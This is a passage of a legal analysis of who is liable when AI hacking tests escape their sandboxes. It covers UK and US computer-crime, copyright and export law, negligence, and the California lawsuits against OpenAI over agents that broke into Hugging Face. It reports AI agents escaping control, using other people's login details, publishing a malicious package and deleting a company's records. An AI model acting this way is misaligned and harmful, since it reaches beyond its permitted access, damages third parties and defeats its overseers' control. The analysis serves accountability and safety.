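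The government does not appear to think that official status is enough protection under the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's sources said it acknowledged in meetings that the Act was constraining law enforcement and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. If the Act constrains them, there is no obvious reason it would not also constrain AISI. The sources thought the government had designed the reform mainly to reduce its own legal risk, but nobody has said whether it would cover AISI.

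AISI's main protection against a hacking charge over its July test is therefore that its staff did not knowingly seek unauthorised access, which is also a company's main protection. The planned defence would not help, because the agents did far more than scan and no accredited person carried out their actions.

In January 2025 the UK government still planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By late 2026 it had responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) without committing to this, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko sought amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's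 *Digital Explainer*.

Putting AISI on a statutory footing would not necessarily settle what happens when a test escapes. The MPs pointed out that AISI lacks the power to demand access to developers' models, but that power would not authorise it to enter anyone else's computer. The MPs also want a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. British law already specifically permits testing whether models can produce illegal images, so Parliament could write a similar permission for hacking tests. It would have to decide whether to cover accidental intrusions or only closed tests, which are mostly lawful already.

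## Rules on tools, code and knowledge

A test can break the law even if it never touches anyone else's computer. Some countries punish people who make or supply hacking tools, US copyright law bans bypassing the technical locks on software, and export controls limit who may receive certain hacking software and know-how. The tool offences pose little risk to a developer that keeps its results private, and the copyright ban is relevant only if the model has to break a lock. Export controls can apply as soon as results leave the country or reach foreign staff.

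### Making and supplying hacking tools

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main international treaty on computer crime. Its Article 6, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), requires countries to criminalise producing, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences. The article also covers passwords and access codes, and extends to possessing any of these items. It applies only if the person intends someone to use the item to commit an offence.

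Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime covers tools made "primarily" for crime. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this wording was a compromise that the drafters expected to exclude most dual-use tools. They rejected limiting the article to tools made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could rarely prove that. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intent alone. Article 6 states that it does not cover tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The report gives the example of "cracking-devices" that companies build to test their own products.

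British law has no such design requirement. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to any "article", including any program or data in electronic form. This could include a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a benchmark or an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in). It is an offence to make or supply an article intending that someone will use it for hacking, to obtain one for that purpose, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The section has no exemption for authorised testing, but one is hardly necessary, since attacking a machine with its owner's permission is not a hacking offence.

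The offence based on belief is the most relevant to developers because it does not require a bad motive, though a supplier who merely suspects criminal use does not commit it. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, prosecutors should consider what the article does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it. Sending it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is less likely to suggest an offence than posting it openly. Prosecutors should also consider whether the article was made solely for hacking, is sold through legitimate channels and is widely used for lawful purposes.

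These questions favour a general-purpose model, because most people use it for things other than crime. Removing its filters for a test adapts it for measurement, not for crime. But developers know that some criminals use their models. Happe and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports about such abuse. If "likely" meant only that at least one user would commit an offence, releasing any popular and capable model would be a crime, and so would releasing many ordinary network tools. The prosecutors' questions suggest a narrower reading, although they do not bind a court.

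The software that runs a test is also fairly safe legally, since its makers built it for testing. An exploit is much closer to what legislators meant to target. Astra's working attack on a browser has no function except to break in, and nobody sells it or uses it for everyday work. But a developer that keeps the exploit on its own machines has neither supplied it nor made it for use in a crime. Giving it to the browser's maker should also be safe. The risk comes from posting the exploit before the maker has fixed the flaw, because the developer would then find it hard to deny believing that criminals were likely to use it.

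Supplying an unfiltered model to an outside evaluator is less legally risky than the 2026 incidents might suggest. Section 3A requires a belief that someone is likely to use the model to commit an offence. After those incidents, a developer might expect such a model to enter a stranger's system occasionally, but if an agent breaks in by accident, there may be no person who has committed an offence.

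The clearest hacking tool in the 2026 incidents was the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI. Nobody is known to have intended that, so a charge under Article 6 or section 3A would probably fail for lack of intent, as a hacking charge would. Article 12 of the Council of Europe's convention requires countries to hold companies liable when poor supervision by a senior person makes an offence possible, but a human under the company's authority must still have committed the offence.

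The people British prosecutors have pursued look very different from AI developers testing their own models. The Crown Prosecution Service's examples include Lewys Martin, who attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. He pleaded guilty to several computer offences, including one under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, and received a two-year prison sentence.

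The United States has no general federal offence of making a hacking tool. The convention lets countries opt out of most of Article 6, but they must still criminalise selling or distributing passwords. The CFAA does so where the person intends to defraud. The transcripts of OpenAI's tests may contain working passwords, because its agents collected other people's login details. Keeping the transcripts as evidence or showing them to investigators does not involve an intent to defraud, but a careful developer would remove the passwords before sharing the files.

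### Bypassing the locks on software

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress added it in 1998, mainly to protect films and music from copying, but software is also a copyrighted work. Section 1201 therefore matters in case B, when a model takes apart someone else's product to look for unknown flaws.

Many case B tests don't involve a lock. Most closed-source programs reach customers as compiled code, which is hard to read, but nothing prevents people from examining it. Happe and colleagues note that language models can turn such code back into source code. Doing that alone probably does not violate section 1201. Decrypting a router's built-in software or defeating a licence check that controls access to a program probably does, unless an exception applies.

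Liability requires much less fault than it does for hacking. A criminal conviction requires the person to have acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, but a civil claim requires no intent. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing, though it may reduce the damages if the violator had no reason to know it was breaking the law. A developer may therefore owe money even if its model breaks a lock that nobody asked it to break. A court that treats software as its user's instrument would probably reject the argument that the model acted alone.

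Developers can rely on two exceptions. One is in the statute itself, at section 1201(j). It lets a person bypass a lock when accessing a computer solely for good-faith security testing, with permission from the computer's owner or operator. The testing must not break other laws, including the CFAA. A court also considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the maker, and whether the tester stored them in a way that could help others break the law. A developer can authorise testing on its own machine, and reporting flaws to the maker counts in its favour. Leaving working exploits where agents or outsiders could reach them would count against the developer.

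The other exception is a temporary exemption in federal regulations, 37 CFR 201.40, for good-faith security research on computer programs. The program must run on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner has given permission. The Department of Justice later used this exemption's definition in its charging policy, so a developer that is also testing to get a score faces the same doubt about the word "solely". But the copyright version is more specific about the setting. It requires an "environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", which comes close to describing a sealed test environment. A developer that knows its sandbox has leaked would find this condition harder to meet.

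A developer has a good claim to the exemption if it buys a router, lets an offline model decrypt the router's software and reports the flaws the model finds. The claim is weaker if the developer mainly wants the decrypted code as training data for its next model. Testing an online service on the maker's servers requires the operator's permission, as it does under hacking law.

Neither exception overrides a software licence. In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence term that prohibited reverse engineering, so the developer may still have broken a contract. The temporary exemption covers only bypassing a lock. Section 1201 separately bans supplying tools whose primary purpose is to bypass access locks, and the Librarian of Congress, who grants the temporary exemptions, cannot relax that ban. The permanent exception does allow tools made solely for the testing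 it covers. A developer that sends an outside evaluator a program for removing a lock should therefore make sure that the evaluator's work also meets the permanent exception.

In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to extend the exemptions to research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters wanted to protect people who get around a model's safeguards to look for problems such as bias, which the security exemption may not cover. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, accepted that such research was important. But she concluded that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because they came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, including the power to close accounts, and not from section 1201.

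The refusal hardly affects developers, because a developer that switches off its own filters is not bypassing anyone else's lock. Outside evaluators normally have the developer's consent. The refusal mainly affects independent researchers, who neither own the filters nor have the developer's consent.

The U.S. Copyright Office reviews the temporary exemptions every three years and began a new round in June 2026. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the exemptions that people have asked it to renew. According to the office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The security exemption should therefore last until October 2030. The office has grouped the requests for new or broader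 exemptions into ten classes and will take comments on them until March 22, 2027. Any new protection would not start until October 2027.

### Sending hacking software and know-how abroad

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software". According to Happe and colleagues, researchers, software makers and companies that run bug-bounty programmes objected because they feared the controls would obstruct routine work such as sharing information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original text, and the members later narrowed it. The American version took effect in March 2022.

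Intrusion software is software specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that the program runs instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this definition, but the controls do not apply to intrusion software itself. They apply to software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver it (US classification 4D004) and to the technology, in effect the know-how, for developing it (part of 4E001). A detailed explanation of how to build an exploit may therefore fall under these controls even if the finished exploit does not.

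A general-purpose model is probably not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, since it can also write letters and correct spreadsheets. The argument for control is stronger if a developer trains a model further for hacking, or builds a scaffold mainly to create exploits and launch them at targets. A scaffold that only gives a model ordinary debugging tools is much less likely to count as specially designed.

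The technology control does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. These exclusions cover information exchanged with the people responsible for fixing a flaw, handling an incident or coordinating that work. A developer can therefore explain a flaw to a foreign software maker without a licence under this control. The export rules also generally exclude software and information that anyone can freely obtain.

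If an item is controlled and no exclusion applies, a US exporter needs a licence for every country except Canada, unless it can use a licence exception. The most useful one is License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Its availability depends largely on the recipient:

| Recipient of a controlled item | Does ACE allow it? |
|---|---|
| Private evaluator in the UK | Yes |
| UK government body, such as AISI | Yes |
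| Private evaluator in Israel | Yes |
| Israeli government agency | Only for limited police, court and incident-response purposes |
| Private evaluator in China | Generally no, except for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and certain favoured recipients |
| Chinese government agency | No |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |

ACE is never available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer without its owner's permission.

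Suppose a US developer's model writes a browser exploit during a test, and the developer wants a British evaluator to check the result. The developer plans to send the exploit, a program that launches it and the full transcript of the model's work. The exploit alone is probably outside 4D004 and 4E001. The launcher may fall under 4D004, depending on its design. The transcript may fall under 4E001, because it shows step by step how the model developed the exploit. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure does not apply, because the evaluator is checking a score rather than arranging a fix. ACE should cover all three items, because the UK is a permitted destination.

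The remaining question is whether the developer has reason to expect unauthorised use. Under US export rules, being aware that such use is highly probable counts as knowing about it. The share of runs that went wrong in AISI's July test was probably too low to meet that standard. The answer could change if the developer knew that the evaluator planned to repeat a set-up that had regularly led to attacks on outsiders.

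If the evaluator were a private company in China, the same package would probably need a licence. The developer could still send details of the flaw to a Chinese software maker so that the maker could fix its product. The evaluator's own country may also restrict what the evaluator sends back. The EU, for example, controls intrusion software under its Dual-Use Regulation.

Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee inside the United States can also be an export. The law treats it as a "deemed export" to the employee's country, unless the employee is a US permanent resident. ACE covers most deemed exports, including one to a Chinese engineer who reads the transcript in a California office, but not those to nationals of countries such as Iran. If a colleague emails the engineer the same transcript while the engineer is visiting Beijing, the email is an ordinary export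 to China and could require a licence.

These details matter because the Commerce Department can impose civil fines even for an honest mistake, and a wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### Model weights

Many outside evaluators never receive a model's weights and instead use the model remotely while it runs on the developer's computers. The Commerce Department has long taken the view that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Remote access therefore avoids most questions about exporting the model, but not questions about exporting the exploits and transcripts the test produces.

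In January 2025 the department introduced a control on model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Framework. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required a licence to export them to most destinations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. In May 2025, before most of the framework's requirements took effect, the department said it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. It had not replaced the control on weights by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether any rule from 2026 does so. More general controls still apply, such as those on knowingly supplying military intelligence agencies in China or Russia.

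The abandoned rule would have been a poor control on hacking ability. It was based on the computing power used in training, so it could have covered a huge model with little hacking skill and missed a small one trained to hack. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models that people can run on their own machines performed competitively in penetration testing.

### Purpose, design and recipient

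The rules differ in what they ask a developer to prove or check:

| Rule | Purpose | Design | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Someone must intend a hacking offence | Program made primarily for such offences | Not a separate condition |
| UK section 3A | Intent, or for supply a belief that hacking is likely | Evidence only | Evidence of what the supplier believed |
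| US section 1201 | Decides whether the security exceptions apply | Ban applies only if the software has a lock; separate ban on bypassing tools | Sharing with the maker helps |
| US intrusion-software controls | Disclosure and incident response are partly exempt; known misuse rules out ACE | Decides whether the item is controlled | Decides whether ACE is available |
| Abandoned US weights control | Largely irrelevant | Computing power used in training | Country and ownership |

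Rules based on purpose are the easiest for an honest tester to satisfy, but they depend on evidence of what people intended. Rules based on design are more predictable for traditional tools, whose functions a lawyer can list. They work less well for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write an exploit or a patch. Rules based on the recipient avoid that problem, but they require a specific recipient to check, and there isn't one once someone publishes a model's weights.

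US export controls and British law also create opposite incentives on publication. Posting a working exploit on a public website takes it outside US export controls, while privately sending its transcript to a trusted evaluator abroad may require a licence exception. Under British law, the public post is riskier. Until a fix is available, the safest recipient is usually the maker of the affected software. Reporting the flaw to the maker strengthens a claim to the copyright exceptions, normally falls within the export exclusion for disclosure and gives a prosecutor little reason to suspect a criminal purpose.

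## Civil liability and consumer-protection enforcement

A court can make a developer pay when its test breaks into a stranger's system, even if nobody intended the break-in. The victim can sue for negligence, which requires only carelessness, and state and federal agencies can seek penalties or limits on future tests. For a developer in case D, a civil suit is therefore a more realistic threat than a hacking charge.

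Hugging Face, the victim best placed to sue, has so far not gone to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long cases against the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He asked OpenAI for complete records of its agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power to develop cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The main lawsuits over the break-in have come from the state of California and a non-profit that was not hacked.

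### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage the law compensates.

Duty is probably the easiest element of negligence to prove in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Courts sometimes make exceptions, using factors from Rowland v. Christian (1968) that include how foreseeable the harm was and how much a duty would burden the defendant. A developer that removes a model's filters and tells the model to attack computers can foresee that it might attack the wrong ones.

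Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of breach in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Under his formula, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a series of tests has a 1% chance of causing an intrusion that would cost a stranger $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so the developer should spend $2,000 to have an engineer confirm that the network is isolated. If earlier incidents show that the chance is closer to 10%, the expected loss is about $50,000, and the developer should probably also pay someone to watch the runs. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the same reasoning makes a test with weak controls much harder to defend after repeated incidents.

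IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. Those that OpenAI did not publish would help show what it could foresee, but not what other developers could.

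The same complaint describes an escape on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, a plaintiff could argue that the response was careless without showing that OpenAI should have predicted the escape.

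OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This reply could help the plaintiff in a negligence case, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an appeals court held a tug company liable for failing to equip its tugs with working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them. Federal practices for handling incidents could also become evidence of what a careful developer does.

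To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. This is fairly simple to show for the tests at Irregular, where someone could have checked whether the models were online. OpenAI can argue that nobody knew about the flaw its agents used to get out in July. A plaintiff could reply that OpenAI should not have restarted the tests with the same type of server three days after finding one compromised.

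The developer may also blame the victim's security. Hugging Face found two flaws in its dataset processor when it reconstructed the incident, according to IBTimes UK. California reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim that was 20% to blame for a $1 million loss would recover $800,000. But a flaw does not prove carelessness, since nearly all complex software has flaws.

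Damage may be the hardest element to prove, because compensation for purely financial losses is often unavailable in negligence. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak but had suffered no personal injury or property damage. Most of a hacking victim's losses are also financial, such as the cost of investigating. The victim could argue that altered machines or deleted data are damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted would therefore have a better claim than one whose files a model had only copied.

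### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm it caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts impose this on "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: the likelihood of harm, its severity, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the location suits it, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

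There is a reasonable case for applying strict liability to tests with safeguards off. Few organisations run them, and strangers cannot protect themselves against a test they know nothing about. Strict liability would also give developers a financial reason to skip tests of little value, because they would have to pay even for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, which they do not pay for under negligence.

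The main objection to strict liability is that care can remove most of the risk. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car, and an appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling can prevent such leaks. The same reasoning applies to a model that escapes because nobody checked its internet connection. The newer Restatement (Third) is another obstacle. It limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those with a serious risk of physical harm, which breaking into a database seldom causes.

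Developers could also argue that strict liability would discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities, but they could often reduce their exposure by sealing the test environment, which weakens the argument. Still, under current law a court would probably not impose strict liability on a closed test. A plaintiff would have a better argument against a tester that deliberately puts an unfiltered model online, but would still have to address the lack of physical harm. A legislature could remove the physical-harm requirement.

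### Suing under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). The case must involve one of five listed harms. After a failed test, the most likely is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Damage to ten or more computers can raise a criminal sentence but is not on the civil list. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems, which would therefore not be enough for a lawsuit.

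Suppose a model breaks into a small company's server and copies its source code. These invented figures show how the company might calculate its loss:

| Cost | Amount | Counts towards the $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours of staff time tracing the intrusion, at $100 an hour | $4,000 | Yes |
| 8 hours of staff time rebuilding the server, at $100 an hour | $800 | Yes |
| 12 hours of outside forensic help, at $300 an hour | $3,600 | Yes |
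| Public-relations advice | $5,000 | Probably not |
| Commercial value of the copied code | $50,000 | Probably not |

The qualifying loss is $8,400, so the company can sue. If its own staff had done all the work in the first two rows and it had hired nobody, the total would have been $4,800, too little to sue. In United States v. Middleton (2000), an appeals court counted salaried employees' time as part of the cost of an intrusion. The value of the code is hard to include because, as the Supreme Court observed in Van Buren, the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms. Lost revenue counts only if the intrusion interrupted the company's service.

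A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still prove a violation of the CFAA, and the offences that cover break-ins require intentional access. Section 1030(g) also rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. A developer could use this exclusion against a plaintiff whose real complaint is that the model or its sandbox was badly designed. The civil action is therefore much more useful against someone who deliberately sends an agent into a system than against a tester whose agent escapes.

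### California's hacking law and the autonomy defence

California's hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, also lets owners of computers and data sue. It has no $5,000 minimum, so the company that lost $4,800 could sue under it. The owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, even if the check finds no changes.

Section 502 also covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. That wording fits the launch of an AI agent better than the CFAA's does. But the person must act knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only afterwards.

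Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, bars certain defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to defendants that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The rule could therefore cover both a model's developer and an outside evaluator that uses the model.

The rule removes only that defence. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the plaintiff must still prove its claim. In a negligence case, a developer cannot avoid responsibility by calling the agent's decision to attack an independent cause, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care.

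The rule helps plaintiffs much less under section 502, because they must prove knowledge as part of their case. A developer that says "none of our staff knew" is arguing that the plaintiff has not proved it. The plaintiff could reply that this is the autonomy defence in different words, since the only reason staff did not know is that the agents acted alone. The text better supports the developer, because section 1714.46 bars a defence but does not attribute an AI system's knowledge to the company that made it.

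### The lawsuit by LASST

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he had decided it was important that "somebody do it" after Hugging Face indicated it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

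LASST does not own the computers involved, so it cannot sue directly under section 502. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge "unlawful" or "unfair" business practices. To show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, the complaint alleges three violations of section 502, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI allegedly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. The complaint also cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

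LASST has two ways of proving knowledge. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST has vivid evidence of the agents' knowledge, since Bot Mutiny reports that one agent had called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", but it would need a court to treat that knowledge as OpenAI's. The best evidence of the staff's knowledge is that OpenAI decided to restart the tests knowing that its environment had failed. But the attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun, so that decision does not show that the company avoided learning about it.

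The unfairness claim could avoid this problem, because a practice can be unfair without breaking another law. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. California courts have used several tests for unfairness, including one that weighs a practice's usefulness against its harm. Under that test, OpenAI could argue that measuring dangerous abilities protects the public.

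LASST must first show that it has standing, meaning that it has itself been injured enough to bring the case. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It claims it was injured because its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to give three briefings about the incident to regulators, civil society and the public.

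That may be enough in California. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The doctors' association in that case had diverted staff to help members deal with an insurer's policy. Resources spent on the lawsuit itself do not count. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the incident required no extra work. Showing which projects it delayed would help LASST more than citing its total hours. A federal court would probably have been less receptive, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that advocacy groups cannot create standing merely by spending money to oppose something.

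LASST wants an injunction and its legal costs, but no damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. It would add little protection against an accidental escape, because it would apply only to knowing access. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public, a broader but vague request. An order that named particular precautions would be easier to enforce.

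OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). No ruling had been reported by mid-November.

### California's public-enforcement suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities on November 16. He can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that his office lost money, so he does not have LASST's standing problem. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

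The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This claim is probably safer than one based on hacking law, because the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people but does not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Much will depend on exactly what OpenAI promised.

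The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the community. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for home use despite knowing its dangers, and upheld an order that they pay towards removing it. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta argues that the danger of OpenAI's testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI can reply that break-ins at particular organisations harm those organisations rather than a right everyone shares. Courts elsewhere have worried about extending nuisance law too far, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to opioid marketing.

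The state wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways, especially when a company has misled many people. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. IBTimes UK reported that, as of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's allegations.

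Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On September 28, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight while the state's existing lawsuit continued, Bot Mutiny reported. Such an order could affect every test a developer runs, including closed ones.

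### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency can act against deceptive practices, such as false assurances about testing, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

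The second condition is easy to meet in case D, since people cannot avoid a test they do not know about. Injury to consumers is harder to prove because Hugging Face is a business, although its users, whose login details the agents used, could count as consumers. The FTC would also have to weigh the benefits of testing against the harm, and it could argue that a sealed environment would have provided most of the benefits with much less risk.

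The consumers harmed by an unfair practice need not be the company's own customers. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), Neovi ran a website that let people create and send cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. An appeals court held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice, even though other people had committed the fraud. The FTC could make a similar argument against a developer that gives a dangerous model a poorly controlled internet connection. The comparison is imperfect because Neovi kept operating after many complaints, whereas some developers did not know that their models were online.

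The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. In 2021, the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main way to obtain refunds directly from federal courts. The agency's usual remedy is an order that regulates the company's future conduct, with substantial fines for breaking it. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a company to make its data security reasonable without saying how. An order about AI tests would therefore need to name specific measures, such as checking network isolation before each run.

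Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, but they cannot award compensation or order a developer to change its tests. Their inquiries affect civil liability mainly by uncovering evidence. For example, a document showing that managers ignored a warning could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

### Contracts between developers and evaluators

A contract between a developer and an outside evaluator can decide which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot take away a third party's right to sue either one. In the tests at Irregular, for example, Irregular ran the environment, while Anthropic supplied the models and told them they were offline, so each company could argue that the other should have checked the connection.

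A company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. This protects a developer only partly, because a victim can also sue the developer for its own carelessness, such as supplying an unfiltered model without confirming that the network was sealed. Anthropic's admissions about how little it checked would help such a victim.

Suppose a victim suffers a $1 million financial loss that negligence law allows it to recover. A California court finds the evaluator 70% responsible for leaving the connection open and the developer 30% responsible for not checking. Each is still liable to the victim for all of the financial loss, so the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which usually has more money. The developer can then seek $700,000 from the evaluator. But if their contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $200,000, the developer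 will bear the other $800,000.

An indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses, could reverse that result. A developer might agree to cover harm caused by the model's unexpected behaviour, and the evaluator harm caused by errors in its network. The Irregular incidents involved both, so a contract would need to specify who pays when the causes overlap. Terms that protect a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury are unenforceable under California law.

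Contract terms that prevent accidents are more useful to the public than payment terms. The contract should name the person who confirms before each run that the environment is sealed, and say who watches the model and who can stop it. A signed confirmation would also help settle disputes about fault. The developer could use it to show that it had checked, and if the evaluator had signed without looking, its carelessness would be easy to prove.

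## AI laws that require, exempt or review testing

Some AI laws now require developers to evaluate how dangerous their models are, including how well they can hack. None of these laws authorizes a developer to access other people's computers during a test, or protects the developer if a required test goes wrong. The European Union imposes the clearest duty to test. US states mostly require developers to assess risks and publish their methods, and the US federal government offers voluntary tests.

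### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act can apply to any developer that offers its models in the EU, even one based in California. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which the leading developers' best models almost certainly exceed.

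Under Article 55(1)(a), the company that puts such a model on the EU market must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Adversarial testing usually means attacking the model, for example by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. A cyber-capability test measures how well the model can attack other systems, so it fits more naturally under the general duty to evaluate.

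The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is clearer. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

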